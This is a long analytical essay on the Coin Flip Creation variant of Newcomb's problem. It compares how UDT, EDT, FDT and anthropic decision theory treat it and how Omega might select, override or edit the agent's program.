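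Another commenter in the thread disagreed with this treatment of UDT. The commenter argued that Omega creates different agents after heads and after tails, so calling them copies is misleading, and plain "egoistic" and "altruistic" would be better labels. More importantly, the commenter argued that the number of worlds should make no difference to a UDT agent, because its sum over worlds is the same whether the tails world exists somewhere or merely might have existed. The commenter still reached the same verdicts as the table, that an egoistic UDT agent one-boxes and an altruistic one is indifferent.

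An altruistic EDT agent's choice, by contrast, depends on the number of worlds. If only one world exists, there is only one player, and learning "I one-boxed" means learning that this player gets $1,000,000. So the agent one-boxes in that case, but is indifferent if both worlds exist. This difference between the two theories bears on Treutlein's later conjecture that UDT turns into an updateless form of EDT if it reasons about its own instances in this way.

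### If Omega reveals the coin

Nesov added a variant in which the agent learns how it was made before it chooses. It can now adopt a policy with a separate entry for each result, which gives four policies:

| Policy | Where the agent has an instance | Value to an egoistic agent | Value to an altruistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box after either result | Heads world | $500,000 | $500,500 |
| Two-box after either result | Tails world | $500 | $500,500 |
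| Do what the coin dictated | Both worlds | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Do the opposite | Neither world | $0 | $500,500 |

Nesov recommends doing what the coin dictated, since this gives the agent access to both worlds. This policy earns $500 more on average than unconditional one-boxing, because the agent also collects $1,000 when the coin lands tails, which happens half the time.

After heads, this agent takes only the box it knows contains the million and leaves the $1,000 in the other. An agent that updates on the coin and still regards both acts as open would compare $1,001,000 for two boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and would take both. Ordinary EDT and CDT agents would reason this way, so Omega couldn't use either as its one-boxer here without adding something to override its reasoning. The UDT agent takes one box for the same reason that it pays in Counterfactual Mugging.

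Nesov says that in this variant it doesn't matter at all what is in the boxes. That holds as long as the agent never does worse by being in a world than by being absent from it. Suppose the agent in the tails world went $5,000 into debt instead of receiving $1,000. Doing what the coin dictated would then be worth $497,500, while one-boxing after either result would be worth $500,000. By the formula, an egoistic agent should therefore one-box after either result, which keeps it out of the tails world.

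The example shows how much the egoistic figures depend on the convention that a world without an instance of the agent counts as zero. One could instead ask how well the agent does on average in the worlds where it exists. In the original problem, the decision stays the same, and the values become $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, the same as under EDT. But in the variant where Omega reveals the coin, unconditional one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000, and doing what the coin dictates only $500,500. Nesov's recommendation there depends on adding up the agent's gains over all worlds without dividing by the chance that it exists. He doesn't argue for this, although it is the natural reading of UDT's sum.

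### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) studies the effect of such conventions in cases where an agent doesn't know which of several people it is. He finds that the right decision depends on what the agent values, even when everyone agrees about the coin. One of his examples is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Someone flips a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person created may buy a coupon for £X that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The question is how high X can be before the agent should refuse.

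Philosophers usually approach this by asking what probability the agent should give to tails once it finds that it exists. One school answers one half and the other two thirds. Armstrong sets that dispute aside. He uses only the probabilities that an outside observer would accept, together with the agent's values and the fact that identical agents decide identically. To separate the kinds of selfishness, he gives the two possible people the names Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Seen from Sleeping Beauty's side, his payoffs in pounds are:

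| | Total altruist | Average altruist | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists (1/4) | −X | −X | −X | −X |
| Heads, Snow White exists (1/4) | −X | −X | 0 | −X |
| Tails, both exist (1/2) | 2 − 2X | 1 − X | 1 − X | 1 − X |
| Highest price worth paying | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A total altruist adds up everyone's gains, and an average altruist divides that total by the number of people. A physically selfish agent cares only about this particular person, so a world that contains Snow White alone is worth nothing to it. A psychologically selfish agent identifies with whoever has the same mind, so it counts Snow White's loss in the heads case as its own. The physically selfish agent's expected value is 1/2 − 3X/4, half the total altruist's 1 − 3X/2, so both stop buying at the same price. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is harder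 to define than altruism, and doubts that the notion is stable.

Nesov's egoistic agent corresponds to the physically selfish column, since it assigns zero to any world that it isn't in. The right choice for a psychologically selfish agent in Coin Flip Creation is less clear. If Omega gives the two agents very different minds, such an agent has no reason to identify with its counterpart, and it one-boxes. But if the two share every memory and trait apart from one hard-coded rule about boxes, it might well regard the counterpart as itself. It would then count $1,000,000 after heads and $1,000 after tails whatever it did, so although it is selfish in an ordinary sense, it would be as indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing as an altruist.

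Armstrong's approach also bears on Treutlein's worry that updatelessness makes no difference here because the agent had no earlier decision to make. When nobody exists before the coin lands, Armstrong asks what an imagined earlier person would have wanted the later ones to do. He justifies this with the principle that how a problem came about is irrelevant if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. So a policy can be right even though nobody was ever able to adopt it. However, the method works best for agents with shared goals. An imagined earlier person who cared equally about both of Omega's possible creations would have no preference between the two rows of the payoff table. Selfish agents need a further principle, since each wants the gains for itself.

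For agents that aren't identical, Armstrong introduces "linkings", which are restrictions on the combinations of decisions that two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. "We will both decide the same way" is self-confirming for two identical agents, but "we will decide in opposite ways" is not, because identical agents who believed it would still decide the same way. Under his anthropic decision theory, an agent should accept a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and maximise expected utility given that linking. He describes the theory as the anthropic version of UDT.

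In Coin Flip Creation, Omega always makes the agents in the two worlds decide in opposite ways, whatever they believe. If both agents are egoistic and follow Nesov's argument, both conclude that they should one-box, but the one in the tails world two-boxes anyway. Nesov's account holds only if the agent in the tails world doesn't reach this conclusion or can't act on it.

Armstrong's results therefore support only part of what Nesov says. They show that an agent's attitude to others can change the right decision in problems of this kind, which fits the difference between the egoistic and altruistic columns. But Armstrong's coupon case doesn't show that a choice can determine which world the chooser is in, because the coin alone determines who exists and the people created choose only whether to buy the coupon.

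### Proving that one-boxing implies a full box

The commenter who corrected Treutlein about copies had spent years writing UDT as logical formulas, and gave a shorter argument for one-boxing that doesn't mention abstract processes. One can prove from the problem's description that one-boxing implies finding money in the opaque box. According to the commenter, a UDT agent needs only this conditional. The agent doesn't have to prove that the box is full or that it will one-box.

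This relies on a version of UDT that Nesov developed with cousin_it, another LessWrong contributor. Let A() be the agent's program, which outputs 1 for one box or 2 for two, and let U() be a program that computes the resulting utility. For a limited time t, the agent searches for proofs of statements of the form

> A() = a ⇒ U() ≥ u

and then performs the act a for which it has found the highest u. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* explains why this works. If the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, then whatever it has proved about the act that the agent actually takes must come true. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a long enough search yields a proof that A() = 1 implies U() ≥ 1,000,000. The agent must then end up with at least a million, which is possible only if it one-boxes.

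The same reasoning partly protects against the trap described earlier, in which an agent proves something absurd about an act because it won't perform that act. If the agent found a proof that some bad act guaranteed a fortune, it would perform the act and not get the fortune, so a sound system can't contain such a proof. An absurdly low guarantee for a good act is also harmless if the search finds the true, higher one too. The time limit is a weakness because a short search may miss the proof the agent needs. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* considers an agent with an oracle that can tell whether any given program ever stops, and therefore whether a search for a proof would ever succeed.

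For Coin Flip Creation the proof takes three lines:

> Suppose A() = 1. If the coin had come up tails, Omega would have built the agent so that A() = 2. So the coin came up heads. After heads, Omega filled the box. So U() = $1,000,000.

A parallel proof shows that A() = 2 implies U() = $1,000. An agent that finds both proofs one-boxes.

The proof treats "if tails, then A() = 2" as an axiom about one particular program. A deterministic program without inputs has the same output however a coin lands. If A outputs 1, the axiom implies that the coin can't come up tails, although the coin is fair. The problem description must therefore mean only that, after tails, Omega builds *some* agent that outputs 2, which can be A only if A outputs 2.

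Once U() is written to reflect this, the shorter argument reduces to Nesov's. U() must now average over both results of the coin and specify whose money counts. If only A's money counts, the agent can prove that one-boxing yields $500,000 and two-boxing yields $500. If every player's money counts, it can prove that both acts yield $500,500. These figures match the payoff table and explain why the commenter's conclusion held only for an egoistic agent.

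They also require Omega to use A whenever A's output fits the coin, an assumption that neither Nesov nor the commenter states. But Omega might have thousands of possible one-boxers to choose from and only a few two-boxers. If h is the chance that Omega uses A after heads given that A one-boxes, and t is the chance that it uses A after tails given that A two-boxes, then one-boxing is worth h × $500,000 to an egoistic agent and two-boxing is worth t × $500. One-boxing is therefore better unless t is at least a thousand times h. That is a wide margin, but the problem description doesn't specify either probability.

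## The case for two boxes, and the claim that there is no choice to make

Nesov's agent takes one box because an agent that did so would have no instance in the tails world. Someone who accepts logical dependence but doesn't think an agent can keep itself out of a world this way will take both boxes. Others think that neither answer can be right, because Omega has already made the decision.

### Why an FDT agent takes both boxes

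An FDT agent treats the coin like the lesion in the Smoking Lesion, since neither models its decision procedure. Omega may have had to reason about that procedure to build an agent that would make the choice set by the coin, but this reasoning affected only the agent, and the money depended only on the coin. The box is therefore equally likely to be full or empty whatever the agent chooses, so the expected payoff is $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. A commenter on Treutlein's post defends two-boxing by considering each coin result separately. After tails, Omega may have given the agent FDT itself, since FDT two-boxes here. The agent gets only $1,000, but EDT would not have helped, because Omega would then have altered the agent until it two-boxed. After heads, Omega must have installed another theory or a modified FDT, and the agent gets the million. The decision did not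 affect the coin in either case. An agent that is sure it runs unmodified FDT can even infer that the coin came up tails and the box is empty. It should still two-box, since $1,000 is better than nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish predictors from lesions by asking which binding commitments a CDT agent would accept. The agent would eagerly accept a commitment to one-box offered before the prediction, because it makes a full box far more likely. It would reject a commitment to refrain from smoking offered before the cancer spreads, because that does nothing for its health. In Coin Flip Creation, nobody exists to accept a commitment before the coin lands. Afterwards, the coin has already determined what goes in the box, so a commitment to one-box could only cost the agent $1,000. In Version 2, Omega simulates the finished agent, so the agent should accept the commitment at any time before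 the simulation. By this test, the original problem belongs with the Smoking Lesion and Version 2 belongs with Newcomb's problem.

This is a strong case against crediting EDT with the million, which one-boxers owe to the coin. It is a weaker case for two-boxing, because the commenter also calls the decision "completely redundant": the agent one-boxes after heads and two-boxes after tails, whatever theory it runs. If so, an agent built after heads can't collect the extra $1,000 and an agent built after tails gets it regardless, so no agent in the problem as stated gains by preferring two boxes.

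### AlephNeil's account of UDT

AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* gives a different argument that leads to taking both boxes. It represents decision problems as trees with three kinds of node. At a Player node the agent acts, and at a Nature node chance picks the branch with fixed probabilities. At an Omega node the branch depends on the agent's strategy, even if the agent has not yet acted on it, as though a telepathic robot had read the agent's mind.

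AlephNeil argues that the Smoking Lesion has a different tree from Newcomb's problem, although it seems at first to have the same one with a less reliable link between the Omega node and the act. AlephNeil's reason is that the lesion has already written part of the agent's source code, whereas Omega doesn't interfere with the code in Newcomb's problem. A UDT agent aims to "wipe the slate clean" before deciding what code to write, so the lesion becomes a Nature node and the agent smokes. If one treats Omega's coin the same way, a UDT agent takes both boxes.

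Treutlein objected that the rewriting can also be correlated with the coin. An agent that cleans out its code and then two-boxes is the kind Omega builds after tails, so it will find an empty box. A commenter who otherwise praised AlephNeil's post likewise thought that reframing the Smoking Lesion to get the correct answer "seems like cheating".

Treutlein is right about the metaphor. If the agent could delete what the coin had put there, Omega's construction would sometimes fail, and this would be a different problem. But AlephNeil gives a better reason for the distinction elsewhere in the post. He holds that there is no difference in principle between himself and an automaton that functions identically, so an Omega node linked to a Player node is equivalent to a second Player node at which the agent makes the same choice. One can't replace a coin or a lesion with a Player node, because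 neither functions as the agent does. This argument is close to the FDT argument, and it doesn't require the agent to override how it was built.

### Six children and three gurus

A commenter on Treutlein's post used a story to test the credit given to EDT. Three gurus teach CDT, EDT and a logical decision theory to the orphans in their care. Omega flips its coin for six children, gets three heads and three tails, and gives each guru one child of each kind. The CDT guru's pupils both try to take two boxes. One succeeds, but the other mysteriously takes one box and gets the million. The EDT guru's pupils both try to take one box, but one of them mysteriously takes two. The third guru's pupils also split.

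Each guru's pupils receive $1,001,000 between them, an average of $500,500, so the average is the same whatever the children learned. It differs by what they took, with the three one-boxers receiving $1,000,000 each and the three two-boxers $1,000 each. The commenter concludes that the problem separates the act from the intended act, and that it is therefore a mistake to credit EDT with the success of the children built after heads.

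Treutlein replied that if the gurus really changed the children's decision algorithms, the correlation with the coin would disappear. If it didn't, Omega must have taken the teaching into account. For example, Omega could have built the child so that the "wrong" theory never convinced it. The child would then think and act as the coin required, and no intention would be thwarted. Another reader didn't think thwarted intentions were strange, since people often decide to work and then waste their time.

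Treutlein also argued that one could tell the same story about Newcomb's problem. Suppose Omega made its prediction ten years ago, and the agent has since studied with a guru. The agent will feel as free as ever when it chooses, and will then find that Omega had taken the guru into account.

This comparison doesn't help him much. If Omega takes the guru into account in Newcomb's problem, a guru who teaches one-boxing makes the pupils rich, because Omega foresees the effect of the lessons and fills their boxes. No guru can do this in Coin Flip Creation. Treutlein's reply removes the mystery of a child's hand going to the wrong box by letting the coin decide which theory each child finds convincing. If the children who believe in EDT are rich, it is because Omega gave that belief to the children whose boxes it filled.

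### Is there a question to answer?

On 30 March 2022, five years after Treutlein's post, Heighn published *No, EDT did not get it right all along*, which went further and rejected the question of whether to take one box or two. Heighn argued that the question must be put either to an agent built after heads or to one built after tails, and that in each case the problem statement already contains the answer. Heighn would like to say that an FDT agent rightly two-boxes, but after heads no FDT agent is left to ask, because Omega has turned it into a one-boxer. After tails the question is coherent, and two-boxing is correct because $1,000 is more than nothing. The coin determines everything else, so on this view no theory gets the problem right or wrong.

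Heighn prefers to ask which decision procedure an agent should run. That question has a good answer in Newcomb's problem, but Heighn thinks it makes no sense in Coin Flip Creation, because the coin flip has determined the procedure. The same objection applies to Version 2, because the coin flip still determines what Omega's simulation will show.

A commenter under Heighn's post argued that we can normally imagine an agent asking us what to do and then following our advice, but Omega's agents can't do this because Omega has programmed them to ignore whatever we say. The commenter considered this a much stronger restriction than determinism, since an ordinary deterministic agent may act differently after hearing a good argument, and hesitated to call Omega's creations agents at all. Heighn disagreed that their agency was in doubt, arguing that if Omega installs a decision theory that happens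 to produce the required act, the result is as much an agent as any other program with a decision theory.

That concession weakens the objection. An agent with EDT installed still compares two options and chooses the one it ranks higher, so advice about the comparison can be useful to it. Omega only rules out a different result. The question "what should I do?" therefore makes sense to the agent, even if no answer could make it depart from its design. Heighn's argument is more convincing as a claim about evidence: one can't rank decision theories by how well their followers do in a problem whose setup determines who follows which theory.

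It also depends on a view about what decision theory evaluates. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a critic rejects Heighn's favourite question of which theory one would want to run, pointing out that a demon could pay a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT and that this wouldn't count against FDT. The critic argues that an agent already in a situation cares only about what it can get from the act, not about how well its type does on average. By that standard, Coin Flip Creation needs no special treatment. The agent can ask what each act would add to its wealth, and a second box adds $1,000.

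### The agent who always takes one box

Another commenter on Treutlein's post imagined Bob, an agent who always one-boxes. Omega can't put Bob in the problem, because it could never create him if the coin landed tails. The commenter was wary of any problem that isn't compatible with every possible decision algorithm.

Nesov starts from the same fact but takes it as the reason to one-box. Heighn's complaint that no FDT agent survives after heads is the same observation about an algorithm that two-boxes. All three therefore agree about which algorithms can appear in which world. Nesov has the agent count this as a consequence of its choice, while the critics treat it as a fault in the problem.

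Requiring a decision problem to be compatible with every algorithm is too strict. In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, nobody who would take both boxes on seeing the million ever sees it, yet people on both sides argue about that case without calling it meaningless. A commenter on *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer* similarly notes that the usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify who gets to play, and imagines a miserly Omega who hardly ever offers the game to one-boxers.

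Suppose this Omega predicts perfectly and admits every two-boxer but only one one-boxer in 5,000. Before anyone knows who will play, the policies are worth:

> One box: 1/5,000 × $1,000,000 = $200
>
> Two boxes: 1 × $1,000 = $1,000

Two-boxing is now the better policy, although an EDT agent who gets to play will still compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and take one box. The rule about who gets to play changes which policy is better, but choosing between them still makes sense. So Bob's absence from the tails world is not enough to disqualify Coin Flip Creation as a decision problem.

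The miserly Omega, however, turns people away because of what they would do, whereas in Coin Flip Creation Omega always creates somebody. One can describe this person either as a different agent who took Bob's place or as Bob with his choice altered. Nesov's argument depends on the first description, but the child who tries to take one box and finds itself taking two fits the second.

### What makes a decision problem fair

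Even a coherent problem may be a poor test of decision theories. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, which concerns the forerunner of FDT, calls a problem fair if the reward depends on what the agent chooses in that problem, not on how it chooses or what it does elsewhere. Its example of an unfair problem is Discrimination, in which Omega leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the agent runs TDT and otherwise puts in the million. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction, arguing that agents might have no control over which procedure they run but do control which act they output.

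An unfair problem can still have a right answer. A TDT agent in Discrimination should take both boxes and leave with $1,000, even though other agents get far more. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* says that in such cases, winning as much as possible is different from winning more than every other possible agent. Since anybody can invent an unfair problem that favours any theory, we learn little from the results about which theory is good.

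Coin Flip Creation technically meets the definition of fairness when Omega's construction never fails. Everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and everyone who takes two gets $1,000, however they reached their decision, but only because the coin forces the act and the money to match. If the construction occasionally fails, the same act earns different amounts depending on how Omega made the agent. Version 2 is fairer because the money depends on the simulated act.

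Yudkowsky and Soares's defence of Newcomb's problem depends on every agent being able to take one box. Neither version meets this condition, because Omega has built some of the agents to take two.

The first problem in *Problematic Problems for TDT* shows that a problem can be unfair even if its rewards depend only on acts. Omega simulates a TDT agent and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxes, regardless of who is now playing. A TDT agent knows that its choice must match the simulated one, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Agents with other theories can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The reward depends only on which boxes the simulated agent and the player take, yet the TDT agent can't obtain what the others can. One commenter said the problem is unfair because only the other agents know that they are not the agent in the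 simulation. Coin Flip Creation has a more extreme version of this defect, since each agent Omega builds can obtain only one of the two rewards.

Nesov's reading makes the problem fairer. If the algorithm's output determines which world it can be in, any algorithm can get the million by one-boxing, provided Omega doesn't favour particular algorithms. If Omega always installs EDT after heads, a TDT agent that one-boxes for Nesov's reasons will never exist, so it can't collect anything.

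### Why the one-boxers are rich

Evidential decision theorists often ask causal decision theorists, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells presents the argument behind this question as an inference to the best explanation. Agents who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem are richer on average than agents who follow CDT, and the proposed explanation is that EDT gives better advice. Wells defends the causal theorist's reply that the two groups had different opportunities.

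Wells illustrates this with Bluecomb, a problem in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes and leaves it empty otherwise. Each month Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue becomes very rich but forgoes $1,000 a month by leaving the second box, while Green could not have done any better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way if the predictor looks for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have.

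FDT's defenders would reject this for Newcomb's problem, because they think an agent's opportunity there depends on the output of its own procedure. They can accept it for Coin Flip Creation, where the agents built after heads correspond to the blue-eyed players, and nothing in their reasoning filled the box. The analogy is imperfect because Blue knows the colour of his eyes and Omega's agents don't know how the coin fell. This difference matters to an EDT agent, which would two-box in Bluecomb once it knew its eye colour, but it doesn't change the explanation of who is rich.

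Wells accepts that wealth can be evidence of rationality if everyone has had the same chances, and he constructs such a case against EDT. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent may take the box for free or, absurdly, buy it for $3,000. A predictor has set a light using a rule that combines the box's contents with a prediction of whether the agent will buy it or take it for free. The agent must pay $2,000 to choose without seeing the light.

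Under the rule, buying is better news than taking the box for free, whether the light is on or off. If the light is on and the predictor is perfect, an agent who buys is certain to gain $3,000, while one who takes the box for free has a one-in-three chance of the invoice and an expected gain of about $2,667. But buying loses $2,000 on average. An EDT agent that foresees its own reaction pays the fee, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Both agents have an even chance of the cheque, so Wells attributes the difference to their theories.

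Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, wants a much closer link between rationality and success. He proposes treating decision problems as experiments, and thinks people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they vary different things. If the experiment varies the act and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If it varies the agent's decision theory and lets the predictor respond, theories that recommend one-boxing earn far more. A third option is to leave the prediction uncontrolled and record how much people who take each act receive. Greene thinks this would suit an evidential decision theorist, but he sees a difficulty in that it may favor the equivalent of one-boxing in medical Newcomb problems.

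The gurus provide Greene's second experiment for Coin Flip Creation, since each theory gets one child built after heads and one built after tails. With perfect construction, the theories tie. To see whether the teaching has any effect, suppose that it prevails over Omega's construction one time in a hundred. The average payoffs per pupil are then:

| | Original problem | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
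| Guru teaches pupils to take both boxes | $500,505 | $495,505 |
| Guru teaches pupils to take one box | $500,495 | $505,495 |

In the original problem, learning to two-box is worth $10, which is 1% of the $1,000 in the transparent box. In Version 2, learning to one-box is worth $9,990, because Omega's simulation detects the lesson whenever it works. An FDT guru would teach two-boxing in the original problem and one-boxing in Version 2, and would have the richer pupils in both. This partly answers Treutlein's complaint that the two versions deserve the same choice, but only when construction is imperfect. Both advantages fall to zero as the chance that the teaching prevails falls to zero.

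Grouped by act, one-boxers in the original problem average $995,000 and two-boxers $6,000, even though the guru who recommends two boxes has slightly richer pupils. Treutlein could say that the agent in front of the boxes isn't choosing a guru and should take the act that goes with $995,000. But this average is the evidential expected value of one-boxing, and whether a rational agent should maximise that value is what is in dispute, as Wells says of the same argument in Newcomb's problem.

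## How Omega builds the agent and what counts as the same algorithm

Treutlein left open how Omega makes the agent choose as the coin requires, and the right answer depends on the method. Omega might put a different agent in front of the boxes, as Nesov assumes, or force the same agent to act against its decision, as in the story of the gurus.

Nate Soares illustrates why the gap matters with a small case in the notes that introduced Omicron. An agent can choose a cookie or a bonk on the head. Someone has tossed a coin that nearly always comes up "bonk", and the agent learns that its choice matches the coin. Soares objects that nothing links the choice to the coin. Whichever way the coin landed, the description doesn't specify what would happen if the agent did the opposite. He thinks the agent can't choose sensibly until someone specifies that.

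Coin Flip Creation needs an answer to the same question, and each of the three constructions below gives a different one. Neither Treutlein nor Nesov worked out these constructions. The payoffs and the verdicts on Nesov's premises are also additions to the published argument.

Throughout, A is a deterministic program that outputs 1 for one box and 2 for both, and it values only what its own instances receive. Every construction begins in the same way:

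```
coin = flip()
if coin == heads:  box = 1,000,000;  want = 1
else:              box = 0;          want = 2
```

### Omega selects a program

```
agent = any program p in the pool with p() == want
play(agent(), box)
```

A is one of many programs in the pool. If A outputs 1, Omega may install it after heads but never after tails. If A would choose against the coin, Omega leaves it in the pool and installs another program. Nesov's premises about the boxes all hold here, including the crucial one that an agent that would choose against the coin never reaches them.

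Let s be the chance that Omega installs A when A's output fits, and suppose it is the same for both results. One-boxing is then worth s × $500,000 and two-boxing s × $500. One-boxing keeps most of its advantage even if Omega picks a program of the wrong kind one time in a hundred:

> One box: s × 0.5 × (0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0) = s × $495,000
>
> Two boxes: s × 0.5 × (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000) = s × $5,500

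The FDT argument for taking two boxes is therefore incomplete, because it covers only what determines the money. Under selection, A's output determines whether A is the one who opens the box, even though it has no effect on what the box contains. An FDT agent that cares only about its own money should include this dependence in its graph, and it will then take one box.

### Omega overrides the program

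```
agent = { run A(); discard the result; output want }
play(agent(), box)
```

This is Treutlein's hard-coded rule on top of a messy human brain. A runs in both worlds and has no influence in either. Its body receives $1,000,000 after heads and $1,000 after tails, an average of $500,500 whatever A outputs. Nesov's premise that the two worlds differ in who is there to decide is false here, so the choice can't keep A out of the tails world. *No, EDT did not get it right all along* objects that the problem already contains its answer, and that objection fits this construction exactly. Demski and Garrabrant note that the parts of an agent embedded in the world can work against each other, as the part that deliberates and the part that moves the hand can here.

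If the rule fails one time in a hundred and lets A's output through, two-boxing is better by $10, as it was for the gurus' pupils. Under selection, one-boxing is still ninety times better.

A slight change to the code makes the case harder:

```
agent = { if A() == want: output A(); else: output want }
```

This agent behaves exactly like the last one. But if A one-boxes, its own output now moves the hand after heads, and the rule takes over only after tails. If we credit A only with the money its output brought in, one-boxing yields $500,000 and two-boxing yields $500. If we credit A with whatever its body receives, both still yield $500,500. Nesov speaks of a different agent being "in control" in the other world, which suggests the first way of counting. This result is awkward for his argument, because a change that affects nobody's behaviour or wealth should hardly settle what the agent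 has reason to do.

### Omega edits the program

```
if A() == want:  agent = A
else:            agent = edit(A, want)    # a variant A′ that outputs want
play(agent(), box)
```

This is close to how Treutlein thought Omega might handle the gurus' pupils. Suppose A one-boxes. If the coin lands tails, Omega installs A′, which has A's memories, A's tastes and nearly all of A's reasoning, but gives more weight to the thought that the box is already full or empty.

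If A′ is a different agent, editing works like selection with s equal to 1. If A′ is still A, the agent is present in both worlds.

| Construction | Where A faces the boxes | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Only where its output fits the coin | s × $500,000 | s × $500 |
| Override | Both worlds | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Editing, A′ is not A | Only where its output fits the coin | $500,000 | $500 |
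| Editing, A′ is A | Both worlds | $500,500 | $500,500 |

An agent that doesn't know which method Omega used can still decide. With perfect construction, one-boxing and two-boxing tie if Omega overrides, so any chance that Omega selects is enough to favour one-boxing. With an error rate of one in a hundred, two-boxing gains $10 if Omega overrides, and one-boxing gains $489,500 if Omega selects and is sure to take A when it fits. One-boxing is then better if the agent gives selection more than about one chance in 49,000. This is a better case for one-boxing than Nesov's own, since it doesn't require Omega to have used the method he imagined. It still works only for an egoist, and only if the agent stays clear about which programs count as itself.

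### The earliest instance

Soares claims that an algorithm with instances at several times can control what comes after each of them, including events before a later instance. But, he writes, "you can't control anything beforewards of your earliest instantiation." He first states this limit for a whole person but, as with Omicron, the instance that matters is usually one of the decision algorithm alone.

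If Omega selects the agent from a pool, the earliest instance of A may be Omega's inspection of that pool. To establish that A outputs 1, Omega has to run A or reason about it accurately, and either counts as an instance of A. In the code above, this happens after the coin has landed and Omega has filled or emptied the box. A's output can therefore control which agent Omega installs, but not the coin or the money, which is exactly the control Nesov's argument requires.

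The inspection is also how an agent can bring about its own absence. After tails, Omega examines A, finds that it one-boxes, and does not select it. But the inspection itself contains an instance of A in the tails world. Strictly speaking, then, A's choice under selection determines in which worlds an instance of it stands in front of the boxes and collects the money, not which worlds contain an instance at all.

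If Omega had instead sorted the pool into one-boxers and two-boxers the day before the flip, A's earliest instance would have come before both the coin flip and the filling of the box. A would still control neither, because neither depends on what Omega found. An event must come after an instance of an algorithm for the algorithm to control it, but that is not sufficient. In Version 2, the contents of the box also depend on what the simulated instance does, so the algorithm controls them. Under overriding, Omega doesn't need to examine A. A's earliest instance may be the one in front of the boxes, and the rule discards that instance's output.

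If the inspection is a simulation that A can't tell from the real situation, even a CDT agent may have reason to take one box. Let q be the probability it assigns to being the simulated instance. If it is simulated, outputting 1 causes Omega to install it after heads, and outputting 2 causes Omega to install it after tails, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 more on average. If it already faces the boxes, two-boxing gains $1,000. One-boxing is better overall when q × $500,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,000, or when q is above about 0.2%. This assumes that the agent cares about the money its installed copy will get, and that Omega always installs A when it fits.

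### Same code, same behaviour or same reasoning

If Omega makes A′ by editing A, the answer depends on whether A′ is still the same algorithm. In UDT's usual form, the agent recognises itself by its source code, which it accesses through quining, a technique that lets a program read its own text. By that standard, A′ is a different agent as soon as Omega changes a character. A copy of A with one variable renamed would also count as different, even though it reasons in the same way and reaches the same conclusion. The standard is also of little use to a human player. *Identity and quining in UDT* points out that it leaves open how agents that lack access to their own code, as humans seem to, should decide.

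It is not always clear what belongs to an agent's code. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai separates the source code from a string that holds all the agent's memories and sensory data. Suppose Omega leaves the code alone and plants the memory of a lecture, which favours one-boxing after heads and two-boxing after tails. A program that follows whichever lecture it remembers is then present in both worlds and averages $500,500. If a program one-boxes whatever it remembers, Omega must use a different program after tails, so the one-boxing program averages $500,000. In a human brain, it may be largely a matter of description whether Omega has altered the reasoning or a memory that feeds into it.

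Sameness of behaviour is easier to apply. A and A′ give different outputs in this problem, so they are different agents and Nesov's verdict follows. But by the same standard, that verdict also follows under overriding. If A one-boxes, the overridden agent behaves as A would after heads and differently after tails, so only the heads agent counts as A, even though A deliberates in both cases. A drawback is that a one-line program that always outputs 1 also counts as A, at least in this problem. It seems odd for an egoist to regard that program's million as its own.

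Soares describes a decision algorithm as part of a larger mind, which suggests that two agents run the same algorithm if they share a core of reasoning. Two people who work out the same simple game by the same calculation share this core, even if they would draw different pictures to amuse a child. He says that their shared algorithm governs both of them and that neither controls the other. By this standard, overriding leaves A intact in both worlds, because the core still runs and only its output is discarded. Editing the calculation that decides how many boxes to take gives A′ a different core, while editing a belief that the calculation uses only gives the same core a different input.

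This standard seems the most faithful to logical dependence, since the things that depend on a calculation are the ones that use its result. But it requires a principled way to decide where the core ends, and Soares doesn't offer one for cases where somebody has deliberately tampered with it.

### Finding an algorithm in a physical world

Caspar Oesterheld doubts that such questions have objective answers. In *Naturalized induction*, he considers an agent that has physical descriptions of several possible worlds, in terms of atoms or the cells of an automaton, and must work out which ones contain it. The difficulty is matching something mental, such as an observation, with something physical.

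His example One Button Per World shows how much the value of an action can depend on whether another agent counts as an instance of you. There are two possible worlds, each with one agent in a room with a button, and the two agents are similar and want the same things. Pressing the button adds 1 unit of utility in world 1 and subtracts 50 in world 2. You know that the agent in world 1 is an instance of you. If the agent in world 2 is one too, and the worlds are equally likely, pressing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5. If it isn't, your existence rules out world 2 and pressing is worth 1. EDT and CDT agree in both cases, so they don't help decide whether the agent in world 2 is an instance of you. The two readings of A′ raise the same problem, with boxes instead of buttons.

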